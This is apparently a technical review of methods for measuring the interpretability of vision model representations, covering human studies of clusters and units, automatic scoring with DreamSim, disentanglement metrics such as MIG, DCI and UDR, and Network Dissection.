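With random negatives, people scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own categories and almost as high on SeLa clusters of purity 0.5 to 0.6. The labels in those SeLa clusters are as mixed as if each cluster were split evenly among 16 to 32 categories, so a researcher who relied on labels would have called the clusters incoherent.

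Some of the themes are easy to see. One SeLa cluster shows babies, which ImageNet has no label for, and its most frequent label is "bassinet". Other clusters split a category sensibly, for example into beach and indoor volleyball, or into close-ups and full-body pictures of snow leopards. Both methods tended to group dogs by fur, surroundings, activity or pose rather than by breed, as ImageNet does.

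The clusterings from SeLa and MoCo also matched each other slightly more closely than either matched ImageNet's labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match, they scored 44.0 against each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 and MoCo 37.3 against the labels. This suggests that the unlabelled themes aren't quirks of one training method, though two methods trained on the same photographs could share biases.

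### How the wrong option changes the score

High scores with random negatives show that people learned something about a cluster, but perhaps not much. Suppose a cluster contains spaniels lying on grass and a participant notices only that it contains dogs. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so a random negative will show something other than a dog about 88% of the time, and the participant will get all of those tasks right. Guessing on the rest adds another 6%, for a total of 94%. If the negatives came from a neighbouring cluster of dogs, the same participant would have to guess every time and would score 50%.

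In the reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, one reviewer made this objection to an earlier version and suspected that random negatives had made the task too easy. Laina and colleagues responded with new results for hard negatives.

Even the purest clusters scored only 72.2% and 74.8% with hard negatives, although nearly all the images in each share a single label. There are three times as many clusters as categories, so the nearest cluster often shows the same kind of object, and there may be no visible difference to learn. For this reason, Laina and colleagues warn against using hard negatives alone. They also didn't test ImageNet's own categories with hard negatives, so there is no figure for how well people separate two similar human-defined categories.

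It seems best to report both scores, since random negatives test whether people can find a theme in a cluster, while hard negatives test whether they can tell where the cluster ends. For the babies, the theme is probably what matters. The boundary matters more to someone who wants to use a cluster as a category, for instance to count animals of one species.

Descriptions did nearly as well as example images in most purity ranges. Descriptions written by people scored 94.3% on SeLa clusters of purity 0.5 to 0.6. In SeLa's lowest purity range they scored 84.2%, against 71.8% for the images. Some of these clusters consist of blurry or grainy photographs, and ten examples may not make that shared trait as obvious as a phrase such as "low quality photo" does.

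Laina and colleagues also generated descriptions automatically. A captioning model described each image, and their method then chose the caption most similar to others in the cluster and least similar to captions from elsewhere. These descriptions scored 94.5% in the 0.5 to 0.6 range, level with the human ones. But 27 different SeLa clusters received the caption "biological species perched on a branch", which could easily be enough to distinguish each cluster from a random negative but not from the other 26. The method also missed visual themes, captioning a cluster of felt-like materials "tennis ball" and a cluster of black circles "cup of coffee". Because the describability tests used only random negatives, the 94.5% score probably overstates how specific the captions are.

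### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand a representation's individual units, rather than its clusters, by letting them control the units. Their task requires a model with a decoder, which turns a representation into a picture. The program picks two representations and shows both pictures. The participant has a slider for each continuous unit of the first representation and must move the sliders until its picture matches the second.

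In the earlier example of the ball, someone with one slider for position and another for brightness can set them one at a time. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each slider changes both properties, so the task should be harder because correcting the position also changes the brightness.

A picture counts as matched when it differs from the target on less than 10% of active pixels for artificial data, or less than 25% for handwritten digits. Participants may skip to the next picture after 30 seconds, or 45 for the digits. The main score is the share of pictures they match.

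Ross and colleagues began with two artificial datasets whose true factors they knew. dSprites contains simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. Sinelines contains curves of the form

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so the five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which training pushes toward a simple distribution of representations) and a model whose units were the true factors. On the digits, where nobody knows the true factors, they compared models from the research on disentanglement. The table shows completion rates for models with five continuous units, from 15 Mechanical Turk participants for each figure.

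| Model | dSprites | Sinelines | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | – | 73% |

The artificial datasets are a sanity check, because the researchers had good reason to expect people to understand the true factors better than an autoencoder's units. The task clearly passed this check on both datasets. Even with the true factors, people failed on a quarter of the dSprites pictures, so a score below 100% partly reflects the time limit and the fiddly sliders.

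The best model on the digits had learned from digit labels, so it was not fully unsupervised, and it gave participants buttons for choosing the digit directly. β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between units, was the best of the models trained without labels. Its lead over the autoencoder is plausible but uncertain with 15 people per model.

The gap between the best and worst models may be larger than the table shows, because on the digits, Ross and colleagues excluded participants who didn't complete a single picture. When they doubled the number of units to ten, they kept 88% of participants for the model with digit labels, and those participants completed 71% of the pictures. For the autoencoder, they kept only 42%, who completed 35%. If everyone excluded had completed none, counting them would lower the completion rates to about 62% and 15%.

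Participants could complete pictures by trial and error without understanding what the sliders did, but this was slow and the time limit penalised it. Ross and colleagues watched ten students work on the digits while thinking aloud. With the autoencoder, some nudged each slider and watched the match percentage, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. With the label-trained model, students knew in advance which slider to use, and several independently gave the same unit similar names, such as "rotation" and "rotate".

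A simpler task failed the same sanity check. Ross and colleagues showed other participants a picture and asked whether one unit's value was low, medium or high, with example pictures for each level. On Sinelines, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The autoencoder's "high" examples often looked so alike that people could match pictures without thinking about the unit. The true phase looks nearly the same at its lowest and highest values because a sine wave repeats. A task with right answers can therefore still be a poor measurement, so researchers should also check it on models whose ranking they already know.

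Interactive reconstruction can't be used on encoders such as DINOv3, which have no decoder, and it would be impractical with 768 sliders. It also needs a measure of similarity that matches what people see, and eight of the ten students complained that the match percentage didn't.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Researchers have mostly studied single units in large vision networks with a prediction task from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Borowski and colleagues used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained with labels. The labels don't specify what its hidden units mean, so the same task would work on an unsupervised encoder.

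In the main version, participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then choose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic feature visualisations help, using real photographs as a simple baseline. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without either. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

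Opinions would have predicted these results poorly. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and on average rated them neither intuitive nor unintuitive, yet the images clearly helped. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants picked the right photograph.

Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that researchers can recruit cheaply online. But everyone can recognise the dogs, cars and furniture in ImageNet, and knowing about neural networks is different from knowing about the subject of the images. If a unit responds to one species of warbler or an early sign of pneumonia, lay people may fail where an ornithologist or a radiologist would succeed. A NeurIPS reviewer raised the same concern about Laina and colleagues' test. A low score from lay people therefore doesn't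 show that nobody can understand a unit.

Borowski and colleagues chose extreme query images to find the best performance that people could reach. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested more precise knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of an average colour, such as grey-brown, covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. To answer, they had to know whether the unit responds to, for example, a dog's eye or its whole face.

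Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. People can do fairly well without references by assuming that the main object matters, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible scored 63%. The explanation utility of the synthetic images was therefore about 8 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the earlier task. If the researchers had left out the condition without references, 68% might have looked like a moderate success.

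The two authors who took the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the paid participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Both studies showed people the same kind of images. These were good enough for people to recognise another extreme example, but did little to help them work out which part of it mattered.

### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Larger models might be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer features have to share each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the task with extreme photographs on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000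 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with the vision transformer and ConvNeXt. More accurate classifiers weren't easier to understand, and neither were models whose decisions more closely resembled people's.

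This is good evidence that interpretability doesn't improve automatically with size, at least in this range. But the largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters, almost 80 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, and none of the nine networks learned from images alone. The study also tested units one at a time. A larger model that represents concepts as directions combining many units could be easier to interpret in a way that this task can't detect.

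The 80% figure also depends on using extreme query images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test with less extreme query images, from around the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell nearly to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to understand in the original task weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

The researchers considered whether this harder test was unfair. If a unit had a group of very strong responses to stripes and a separate group of weaker responses to wheels, reference images of stripes would not help anyone predict its response to wheels. They found no such separate groups in the activity levels, which tapered off smoothly. What the unit responds to could still change gradually as activity falls, but then a label based on the top nine images would be wrong for the rest. The result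 is a strong reason to distrust such labels, and it suggests that interpretability scores should be reported with the range of activity they cover.

### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is affordable for one small network but not for comparing hundreds. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that other researchers had tuned on human judgements to predict how similar two images look to people.

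Let E⁺ be the images that activate a unit most and E⁻ those that activate it least. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and the images in E. For the strongly activating query q⁺ and the weakly activating query q⁻, one calculates

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the answer is. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

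Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ = 0.30, Δ₋ = −0.10, and the difference is 0.40. The paper sets α to 0.16, but with cosine similarities, multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 0.65, and the paper reports averages of 0.99 for some units. Dividing by 0.16 would fit the reported scores better, and gives p = σ(2.5) = 0.92 here.

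The score correlated closely with the human results from the nine networks, at 0.98 for the networks' averages and 0.80 for individual units. The human scores for individual units are noisy because each is based on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82.

They also tested the score on units that nobody had examined. For GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units, then ran the human test with 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units, and their performance had a correlation of 0.85 with the score. This is more convincing than the agreement with old data because the researchers made the prediction before collecting the answers.

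Because their method needed no human participants, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). In an exploratory comparison of a network layer with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, they found no systematic difference.

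A high score may reflect simple detectors, judging by a single training run of ResNet-50. The network scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for example for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

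If so, a unit that responds to blue can score higher than one that recognises a type of boat, and the declining score doesn't mean that training made the network worse in any way a user would care about. The score measures how easily one can match a unit's extreme images by appearance. People would probably find the blue unit easier too, so the automatic version's limitation comes from the human task. Comparing with an untrained network would help, as it does with probes.

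It is less certain that the automatic score is valid for other models. The human tests that supported it used mostly supervised classifiers, and all 835 models in the larger comparison had at least some training on ImageNet labels. A person can notice a small logo shared by nine otherwise very different photographs, but a model of overall similarity may not detect it. Human tests on older models also supported topic coherence, but Hoyle and colleagues later found that it could mislead on newer ones.

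Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that developers will eventually train models to be interpretable by this measure, but doing so would make the score harder to trust. A network might raise its score by making each unit's top images look alike, while the unit's behaviour on other images stays as confusing as before. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of a related danger in automatic scoring of written explanations, where shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate the scores.

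Periodic checks with people are the obvious safeguard, and they needn't be large. The check on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 used 236 participants. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses user studies to test automatic measures of how clear a unit's theme is and whether the unit has several unrelated themes. For a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv3, a reasonable check would sample units with high, middling and low automatic scores, ask people to predict the units' activity on both ordinary and extreme photographs, and include a control group that sees no explanation.

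## Do disentanglement scores measure interpretability?

A representation is disentangled if each latent unit tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position. Researchers used to judge this by looking at latent traversals. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, wanted to "remove the need for a subjective visual evaluation by a human arbiter". Disentanglement scores became the first large attempt to replace visual inspection of image models with a number. Disentanglement can be defined precisely when the true factors are known, and researchers can ensure this by generating images from factors they choose. But the scores measure how units correspond to a list of factors, not whether people understand the units.

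### The β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a small cloud of possible representations instead of a single point. The cloud is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each unit. Higgins and colleagues introduced the best-known disentangling version, the β-VAE, in 2017. Its training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

averaged over images x. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty for the distance between the image's cloud, q(z|x), and a fixed Gaussian, p(z), with mean 0 and variance 1 in every unit. For a unit with mean μ and variance σ², the distance is

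½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A unit that encodes nothing about the image has μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so its penalty is zero. A unit with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25 carries information about the image and has a penalty of 0.82. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE. At β = 6, the penalty for the same information is six times as large, so training tends to keep only the units that improve the reconstruction most.

It isn't obvious why the penalty should separate the factors, since the fixed Gaussian looks the same from every direction. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2020) cites an explanation by Rolinek and colleagues. Details of how VAEs work, together with the penalty, make the decoder behave locally like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Factors then separate if they change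 the pixels by different amounts. For example, moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it. The explanation therefore relies on an assumption about the data, as the impossibility theorem requires.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have a more targeted penalty, on the statistical dependence between units.

### Pictures with known factors

To score a model, researchers need to know the true factors of each image, so they mostly use computer-drawn datasets. One is dSprites, the white shapes from the slider task. Another is Shapes3D, which shows an object in a room. *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) lists the factors of Shapes3D as the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the camera angle.

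The models never see these values during training. The scores do use them, so the learning is unsupervised but the measurement isn't.

### Two scores that hold a factor fixed

To compute the β-VAE score, one picks a factor, such as object size, and draws two batches of 64 pictures in which the objects are all the same size but everything else varies. One then pairs up the pictures, takes the absolute difference between their representations and averages over the 64 pairs. A unit that tracks size will have an average difference near zero. A linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor was constant, and its accuracy is the score. The classifier can combine evidence from several units, so a model can score well even if no single unit tracks size.

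The FactorVAE score makes this harder. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), which still uses the score, describes how to compute it. One draws a batch with one factor fixed, then divides each unit's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset. The unit with the lowest ratio is the batch's "vote". After many batches, each unit is matched with the factor that was most often fixed when it was the vote, and the score is the fraction of new batches in which this matching identifies the fixed factor.

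In the earlier example of the ball, fixing the brightness gives the brightness unit a ratio of 0 and the position unit a ratio of 1, so the vote is always right. In the version rotated by 45 degrees, both units have a ratio of 0.5 whichever factor is fixed, so the vote is random and the score is about 50%.

### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG) doesn't require fixing factors. For each factor z_k, it compares the two units that share the most information with that factor:

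MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(v_first, z_k) − I(v_second, z_k)] / H(z_k)

Here K is the number of factors, I is mutual information and H(z_k) is the entropy of factor z_k. The rotated ball model scores 0 because its two units are equally informative about position and equally informative about brightness.

However, MIG doesn't penalise a unit for encoding several factors at once. For example, suppose a dataset's pictures show a square or a heart, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. If one unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations and a second unit is always 0, the first contains the full 1 bit about shape and the full 1 bit about colour, and the second contains no information. MIG is therefore 1, the highest possible score, although the only active unit mixes both factors.

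### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams split the problem into three measurements, now known as DCI. They train a predictor for each factor from all the units, and record how important each unit i was for predicting each factor j. This gives a table of importances R_ij. Dividing each row by its sum turns it into proportions P_ij, and the unit's disentanglement is

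D_i = 1 − H(P_i)

where H is the entropy, calculated with logarithms to base K so that it runs from 0 to 1.

For example, if a unit's importances for two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the unit scores 0.531. A unit that is nine-tenths about one factor therefore gets little more than half marks. The model's score is an average over units, weighted by their total importance. If a second, nearly unused unit has importances of 0.05 and 0.05, it scores 0 but has only 0.1 of the total importance of 1.1, so the model scores 0.48.

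Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across the units, and measures whether a single unit captures the factor. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors. In the example of squares and hearts, completeness is 1 and disentanglement is 0.

Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on computer-drawn teapots that varied in horizontal angle, elevation and amounts of red, green and blue. They compared four models with ten units each: PCA, two VAEs and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its units can be recovered from its pictures. Their predictors were lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and random forests, which average many decision trees.

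| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VAE (β = 1) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE (β = 6) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of predictor, which changes PCA's disentanglement from 0.29 to 0.50 and determines whether the β-VAE appears slightly better or slightly worse than the ordinary VAE. Eastwood and Williams also relied partly on visual inspection, choosing β = 6 by balancing image quality against "visual disentanglement".

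Completeness can also penalise a sensible representation. The teapot's horizontal angle is circular, so 359 degrees should be next to 0, which isn't possible on a single straight axis. Several models used a few units that resembled sines and cosines of the angle, which lowered their completeness scores.

### Twelve thousand models

By 2018 there were several disentangling methods and several scores, and most papers tested a few of each. Locatello and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, also ran a much larger comparison. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. (The seed determines things like a network's starting weights.) An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added real photographs of a robotic arm and brought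 the total to over 14,000.

Most scores agreed fairly well on dSprites and some of its variants, but only mildly on other datasets. The main exception was Modularity, which measures whether each unit shares information with only one factor. The two scores computed by holding a factor fixed tended to agree with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

Disentanglement scores can correlate across thousands of models and still disagree widely about particular ones. Locatello and colleagues show traversals of two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94), partly because MIG is closer to completeness, as the example of the squares and hearts shows. The results also depend on how one estimates the relation between units and factors. For one model, object colour and size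 appeared to be the most entangled factors when the estimate used importances from decision trees, but camera angle and wall colour did when it used mutual information.

On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in scores, and method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Bachem says the seed has a larger impact than the method or the penalty strength. These averages support that for each factor separately, but the two together matter more than the seed. A paper that trains each method only once could easily report a lucky seed as an improvement.

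Locatello and colleagues found that unsupervised quantities, such as the reconstruction error, were little help in identifying which runs had gone well. They also tested whether the method and regularization strength that scored best in one setting could be reused in another. With the same score and dataset but a new seed, this choice did at least as well as a random one 81.9% of the time. The figure fell to 59.6% on a different dataset and to 52.7% when the score changed as well. Because ties counted as successes, 52.7% is barely better than choosing at random.

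Researchers had also hoped that disentangled representations would need fewer labelled examples for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors, and measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with higher efficiency, although there was some sign of this on Shapes3D. Higher scores did often go with higher accuracy, particularly on the dSprites variants. But DCI is also calculated by predicting the factors, so part of this link may come from how the scores are calculated.

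These results come from small convolutional networks trained on mostly artificial images with independent factors. Locatello and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but named it as a benefit that future work should try to demonstrate.

### Checking the scores against known answers

Researchers still use these scores. *GDLAM* (2026) applies MIG, Modularity and DCI to representations of robot movements, with six factors for the motion of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. *L-VAE* (2025) reports six scores because they define disentanglement differently or measure different aspects of it. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) averages model rankings over four measures, and leaves Modularity out of the main ranking because its value is high even by chance. Using several scores is better than picking a favourable one, but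 an average is hard to interpret if the scores measure different things.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argued that existing scores could fail to reward disentangled representations or to penalise entangled ones. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, worked out when this happens. They generated factors and transformed them by fixed formulas instead of training encoders, so they knew exactly how entangled each representation was. Besides DCI, they tested the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the correlations. MCC was the most common score in their review of 62 papers from neighbouring fields.

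When the factors were independent and there was one unit for each, the main scores were reliable. Other conditions caused errors:

- **Correlated factors.** MCC rose as high as 0.97 for an encoder that mixed all the factors. If the factors nearly always move together, a mixture of them correlates with every one.
- **More units than factors.** DCI disentanglement for a mixed encoder rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten.
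- **Too few samples.** MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples.

All three conditions are likely with a large encoder and real photographs. Boats and water appear together, and nobody knows how many factors there are. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable with fewer than ten samples per unit, so DINOv3's 768 units would require at least 7,680 images with known factors. They recommend always reporting a random encoder's score for comparison.

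Joshi and colleagues write in their summary that DCI disentanglement stays perfect when an encoder loses nine of ten factors, but they report a steady decline in their detailed results. Eastwood and Williams's formula can give very different scores in this case, depending on the predictor. With lasso, the one remaining unit should get almost no weight for the nine factors it can't predict, so it scores about 1. A random forest divides a total importance of 1 among the units for each factor, however bad the prediction is, so a lone unit gets an importance of 1 for all ten factors and scores 0. Disentanglement therefore needs to be read together with informativeness, which would reveal the missing factors under either predictor.

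### Choosing models by agreement

Duan and colleagues proposed a way to choose models without labels, called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). They assume that disentangled models trained on the same data will resemble one another, while entangled models will each be entangled differently. One trains the same method with many seeds and measures how strongly each unit in one model is related to each unit in another. If R(a, b) is the strength of the relation between unit a and unit b, ignoring its sign, the agreement between the two models is

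UDR = [Σ_b r_b² / Σ_a R(a,b) + Σ_a r_a² / Σ_b R(a,b)] / (d_a + d_b)

where r_b and r_a are the largest entries in unit b's column and unit a's row, and d_a and d_b are the numbers of units in each model that carry information. A model's final score is its median agreement with the others.

Two ball models score 1 if each has one position unit and one brightness unit, even if the units are in a different order or one has its sign flipped. If one model is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, every R is about 0.71, so each term is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35 and the score is also 0.35.

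Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when the researchers compared models across all settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR did nearly as well without labels. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers built on the representations, compared with 0.72 for the label-based scores.

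UDR also doesn't require a fixed list of factors. People can describe a colour by its hue and saturation or by its amounts of red, green and blue. A model scores well on a label-based metric only if it learns the version used in the dataset's labels, but it can score well on UDR with either version if the models it is compared with learn the same one.

But models can consistently learn the same representation even if nobody can understand it. PCA has no random seed, so repeated runs on the same images would find identical directions, yet it had by far the lowest disentanglement in the teapot experiment. Duan and colleagues limit their claim to disentangling VAEs, but they also say that these VAEs separate factors because they behave locally like PCA. If bright balls in the training pictures tend to be on the right, every run might learn the same mixture of brightness and position.

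UDR also favours models that learn fewer factors. Among Duan and colleagues' examples, a model with three informative units scored 0.895, one with five scored 0.607 and one with six scored 0.444. They acknowledge this bias and suggest comparing models that have found the same number of factors. When UDR and the FactorVAE score disagreed, they used latent traversals to argue that UDR was right, so the judgement again depended on visual inspection.

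### From factors to understanding

A high label-based score is some evidence that people could understand the units, because researchers usually choose factors that have names. If one unit in a dSprites model tracks only size, most people should be able to work that out. But the strength of this evidence depends on which factors the researchers chose. In the teapot dataset, a unit that tracked hue would score lower for mixing red, green and blue, although many people would find it easier to use than a unit for the amount of green.

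Some scores also ignore the order of a unit's values. Suppose a unit's values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for medium, tiny, large and small. MIG is based on mutual information, so it is the same as if the sizes were in order. But a person moving a slider from 1 to 4 would see the object shrink, grow and shrink again.

Another difficulty is the assumption that factors are independent. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, points out that the features of disentangled models needn't match human concepts, especially without labels, and that human concepts are often not independent. For example, "boat" and "water" are both useful concepts, but a method that looks for independent factors won't necessarily give each its own unit.

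Some researchers distinguish disentanglement from interpretability. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) treats informativeness, separability and interpretability as three dimensions, each with its own metrics. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) calls disentanglement and interpretability "logically separable concepts", but suggests, after an analysis of 159 neurons from a macaque's face area, that they may be related in practice.

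The best evidence from human studies also supports a relation between disentanglement and interpretability. Ross and colleagues found that people reconstructed images more successfully with models that researchers in this field consider more disentangled. But the study used simple images and models with few units, so it doesn't show that a gain of 0.1 in MIG or DCI makes a model easier to understand.

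### Heat maps of disentangled units

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether each unit depends on a different part of the image, as one might expect if each unit tracks a different factor. They used dSprites and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each dataset they trained 120 models, 20 for every combination of two methods (β-VAE and β-TCVAE) and three values of β (1, 5 and 10). They drew a heat map for each unit and measured the correlation between each pair of maps within a model. A low correlation means the units depend on different pixels.

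Higher β went with an only slightly lower value of this correlation on MNIST (ρ = −.15) and a higher value on dSprites (ρ = .43). Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model with the lowest correlation on each dataset, which should have been the easiest to interpret. One unit in the dSprites model depended on the inside of a square in one picture but only on its edges in a similar picture. One unit in the MNIST model responded to one digit but not to a similar-looking one.

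Their explanation is that different factors needn't be in different parts of an image. An encoder can work out both the position and size of a shape from its edges, so two perfectly disentangled units may have nearly the same heat map. They conclude that disentanglement may be the wrong approach for identifying units by their heat maps.

The experiment is convincing about heat maps but is weaker evidence about disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar used β, the penalty strength, as a proxy for disentanglement, but Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between penalty strength and disentanglement scores. Units with similar heat maps can also still be easy to understand. The heat maps for the size and position units may both highlight the edges of a square, but in a latent traversal, changing the size unit makes the square grow and changing the position unit moves it.

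## How closely do learned features match concepts that people have labelled?

Disentanglement scores require images generated from known factors, but the factors behind ordinary photographs are unknown. To score an encoder on photographs, researchers can instead compare its units or clusters with labels that people have given the images, such as "dog", "striped" or "kitchen". They name a unit "dog" if it is active wherever a dog appears, and score the encoder by counting such matches. Once people have labelled the images, researchers can use them to test any number of models.

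### Comparing a unit with labelled regions

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged several labelled image collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

A unit in a convolutional network has a separate activity level at each position in the image, so one can map where it is active. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as active only at the 0.5% of positions where its activity was highest across the whole collection. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and compared it with the labelled region for each concept:

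IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

A unit's score for a concept is the number of pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Both counts are totals over all the relevant images. For example, if a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000 and the two regions share 600, the score is 600/3,400, or about 0.18. The unit is named after its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one unit named after them.

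A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. For very common concepts, however, it can be impossible to reach. If grey covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels, all of them grey, scores only 0.5/20 = 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks.

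Network Dissection also asked people to check the names it gave to units. Participants saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether the name described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of a supervised AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the names and 82% of the descriptions. These percentages cover only units that people had already been able to describe, which included 194 of the 256 units in the last layer.

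In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied the method to 12 self-supervised networks, which had learned tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Many of their units matched textures but few matched objects, and a network trained with scene labels matched the most concepts. A network that had learned to colour grey photographs had almost no units for colours, which its input never contained. The network that predicted sounds had some units for objects and parts, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps it predict sounds.

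The finding that self-supervised units mostly track textures depends on texture names, which were the least reliable. In the last layer of the supervised AlexNet, participants accepted only 39% of texture names, compared with 75% of object names. The finding also predates SimCLR and DINO, so it provides little evidence about current encoders.

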